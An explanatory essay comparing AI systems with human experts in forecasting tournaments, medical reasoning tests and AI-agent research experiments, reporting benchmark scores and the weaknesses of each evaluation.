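On market questions, a system can do well by copying the price it receives with the question. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The natural test is therefore whether a system's forecasts are more accurate than the price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous forecasting analyst, compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the price. As of 11 August 2026, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is needed because about 26 of the 527 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck even if none differed from the price in accuracy.

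Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close to beating the market price. This weakens the claim that AI has shown independent judgement on market questions, but it does not show that superforecasters have an advantage there either.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, largely because it relied on market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was at times below 90%. When an event happens, the Brier score for a 90% forecast is only 0.01 worse than for a 100% forecast. The test began with the November 2024 decision, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight a year, so it would take a long time to establish which forecaster was better.

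### Professionals against bots, and the first AI win

Metaculus has a more recent comparison with human forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picked the bot team based on results on the other questions, to avoid choosing a team that had merely been lucky on those 99. The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the bots did worse.

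| Questions | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20.0 | −1.3 |
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numerical | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The professionals' lead over the bots across all questions in 2026 could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins on the rest. Only nine of the shared questions were multiple choice and 21 were numerical with a continuous range, so the results for those types are imprecise. Nine of the ten professionals collected more points than any single bot, so they still looked stronger individually. The result makes Good Judgment's argument from the professionals' large leads in earlier tournaments much weaker.

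Averaging improved the bot team's score, as would be expected if some of the bots' error was noise rather than shared bias. The best bot alone scored −4.5, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included what Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Entrants earned the most points by staying close to the right answer for the longest time, which probably favours bots that can check the news day and night.

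Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A single win among hundreds of entrants could be partly luck, but the bot was also leading a separate competition for AIs. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and all the questions resolved within about four months.

### Research in place of judgement

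Bots and human forecasters can mostly use the same public information, so missing context explains less here than in other fields. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that he still thinks models have worse judgement than people. But he now believes judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to think, because people often use it as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travels. On the performance view of judgement, it doesn't matter whether accuracy comes from instinct or from looking up many base rates.

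That substitution may work less well for other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, they had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens. Causal questions are harder still. Suppose hospitals with many late diagnoses are more likely to buy a screening test. A forecaster could correctly predict more late diagnoses at hospitals that buy the test, but this would not mean that the test causes them.

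The institute is trying to measure causal forecasting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the outcomes. They can't do this with real decisions, such as a hospital's use of a screening test, because the hospital can't repeat the same year without the test. Astral Codex Ten also notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that nobody can quickly test forecasts that span decades.

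### Medicine

Medical exams test knowledge and some reasoning, but the examiner has already selected the relevant facts and decided on the right answer. The models studied by Mancoridis and Hitzig averaged 90% on such questions, whereas those tested on ClinDet-Bench often failed to identify when a missing fact prevented a conclusion.

Doctors also have to decide how much a new fact should change their minds. For the hospital's screening test, they can use Bayes' rule. If the specificity is 95%, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90/0.05, or 18. But doctors have no such figures for much of what a patient tells them.

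Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess this skill. A question describes a patient and a suspected diagnosis, then adds one new fact. The student chooses a number from −2, if the fact makes the diagnosis much less likely, to +2, if it makes it much more likely. Usually, a panel of specialists answers first, and the credit for each answer is the number of specialists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

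In this invented example, a patient has chest pain and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The patient then mentions a long flight. Ten specialists answer as follows.

| Answer | Specialists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

The specialists themselves earn an average credit of 0.77, so a model that scored 77% on questions like this would be level with a typical panel member. That score would not show that the model lacked judgement, even though it is lower than 90% on an exam.

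The method has a weakness when the panel is split. If half the panel answers +1 and half answers −1, both of these opposite answers earn full credit, and an answer of 0 earns nothing even if the fact is uninformative. The panel's disagreement is useful information, but it does not show that both sides are right.

The medical experiments by Watanabe, Chanda, Spitzer and their colleagues tested related skills but did not use this format. CORA, the system that Chanda and colleagues tested, was right more often than physicians were before they saw its advice. This is a real success on questions that physicians found difficult, but the cases were complete and the test makers had already set the answers. In practice, a physician can also examine the patient, look at earlier records and wait to see whether the symptoms change. A model usually has this information only if someone supplies it.

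Models can also drop uncertainty that a doctor has carefully expressed. A doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" means that the evidence is incomplete and the patient may need another test. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a benchmark of 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, each marked on a five-level scale. The three models they tested often preserved the original expressions less than half the time and had trouble distinguishing neighbouring levels. Some changes of wording may be harmless, but if "possible" disappears from a summary, the next doctor may think the diagnosis is confirmed.

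Newer models score near the maximum on many medical exams, so those exams can measure little further progress. The evidence on incomplete cases is less current, because ClinDet-Bench did not cover the latest models. In the randomised trial in a working clinical setting, a chatbot hardly changed physicians' diagnoses and treatment plans, so success on written cases doesn't necessarily carry over to practice.

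### Research

AI researchers can measure some of their work automatically, for instance by checking whether a program runs faster, but no program can reliably decide whether a research question has a convincing answer. Developers have therefore submitted AI-written papers to conferences for peer review, and a few have passed. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop.

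Such successes are hard to interpret, because reviewers are inconsistent and developers don't have to report their failures. If 20 weak papers each had an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one being accepted would be 88%.

Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave them to AI agents that could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

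Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a $3,000 budget for using the model and access to powerful processors for experiments. It had five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and request reviews of its drafts.

| | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
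| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents' engineering was impressive. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault they could not fix was a bug in the software that ran them, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The original authors praised the literature reviews and found the initial ideas similar to their own early approaches. The agents did not fake results to make their papers more attractive, and they dropped appealing claims when the evidence went against them.

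The agents misjudged what the evidence meant and what to do next. The agent working on personas planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. After some positive results with one, it ignored the other two and finished exploring after five hours. The agent working on data shift rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using small or artificial datasets, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. If an experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting a method that works, it will wrongly reject that method 70% of the time.

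The agents had received similar criticism from AI reviewers. One reviewer pointed out that testing six statistics did not show that every approach would fail. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, but the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In other experiments, models sometimes answered faulty questions that they could recognise as faulty when asked to judge them. Here the agents had the objection in writing, more than half of their model budget left and, for most of the project, days left to start again.

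They also lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

### How far two case studies can go

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been harsher than outside reviewers would have been. But bias is unlikely to explain both rejections, because the reviewers gave low scores with high confidence and raised specific objections, and AI reviewers made similar complaints. The AI reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because neither paper was good enough to test whether they would recognise a good one.

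The reason the agents failed is less clear. Members of the research team disagreed about whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or sticking to an early idea. The instructions required a paper and did not let the agents report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The software bug forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five, but the two papers failed in similar ways.

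No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days with the same resources, so the experiment does not show how a person would have done under those limits. It compares the agents with the standard for publication, and the original papers had taken months. Some of the leading researchers openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They published their reasons, reviews and much of the underlying material so that others could check their interpretation.

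Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. The agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving too little for its main experiments, and again produced a negative result without a new contribution. This single rerun makes it less likely that the first software setup caused the failures, but it can't show how the strongest models of autumn 2026 would do. The team had also been unable to test Anthropic's best model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited.

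### Speed of feedback and clarity of the standard

| | Forecasting | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is right | Events, under rules set in advance | Test makers, specialists or the patient's later course | Experts in the subject |
| Time until the result is known | Usually days to months | Immediate in an exam; for a patient, sometimes never | Days for a review, often years for lasting value |
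| Context compared with a professional's | Mostly the same public information | All the selected facts in a test, often fewer in practice | The question, the web and computing power, but not months of work on the problem |
| Effect of newer models | Closed most of the gap in a year | Near the top in exams, unclear on incomplete cases | Similar failures in one rerun |

AI systems have come closest to the best people in forecasting, where the standard is clear and results arrive quickly. Developers can run a bot on hundreds of questions, see where it lost points and change it before the next tournament. AI systems also matched superforecasters on dataset questions before they did on market questions. *Telling the Future* credits models with solving important open problems in mathematics, where others can check a proof step by step.

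Three fields are too few to prove that feedback and clear standards explain the differences, since the tasks also differ in length and difficulty. The research experiment gives a closer comparison because the same agents did both kinds of work in the same week. There, quick feedback was not enough without a standard that the agent could apply itself. When a processor failed, the agent got an error message and could see whether its repair had worked. Reviewers also gave prompt feedback, but an agent told that its data were unconvincing had no equally clear way to tell which new experiment would be convincing.

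The hospital's purchase involves both kinds of problem. A forecasting system might give a good estimate of how many patients will attend screening next year, and the hospital could check it twelve months later. But the hospital could not use attendance figures to decide whether the earlier diagnoses are worth the false alarms.
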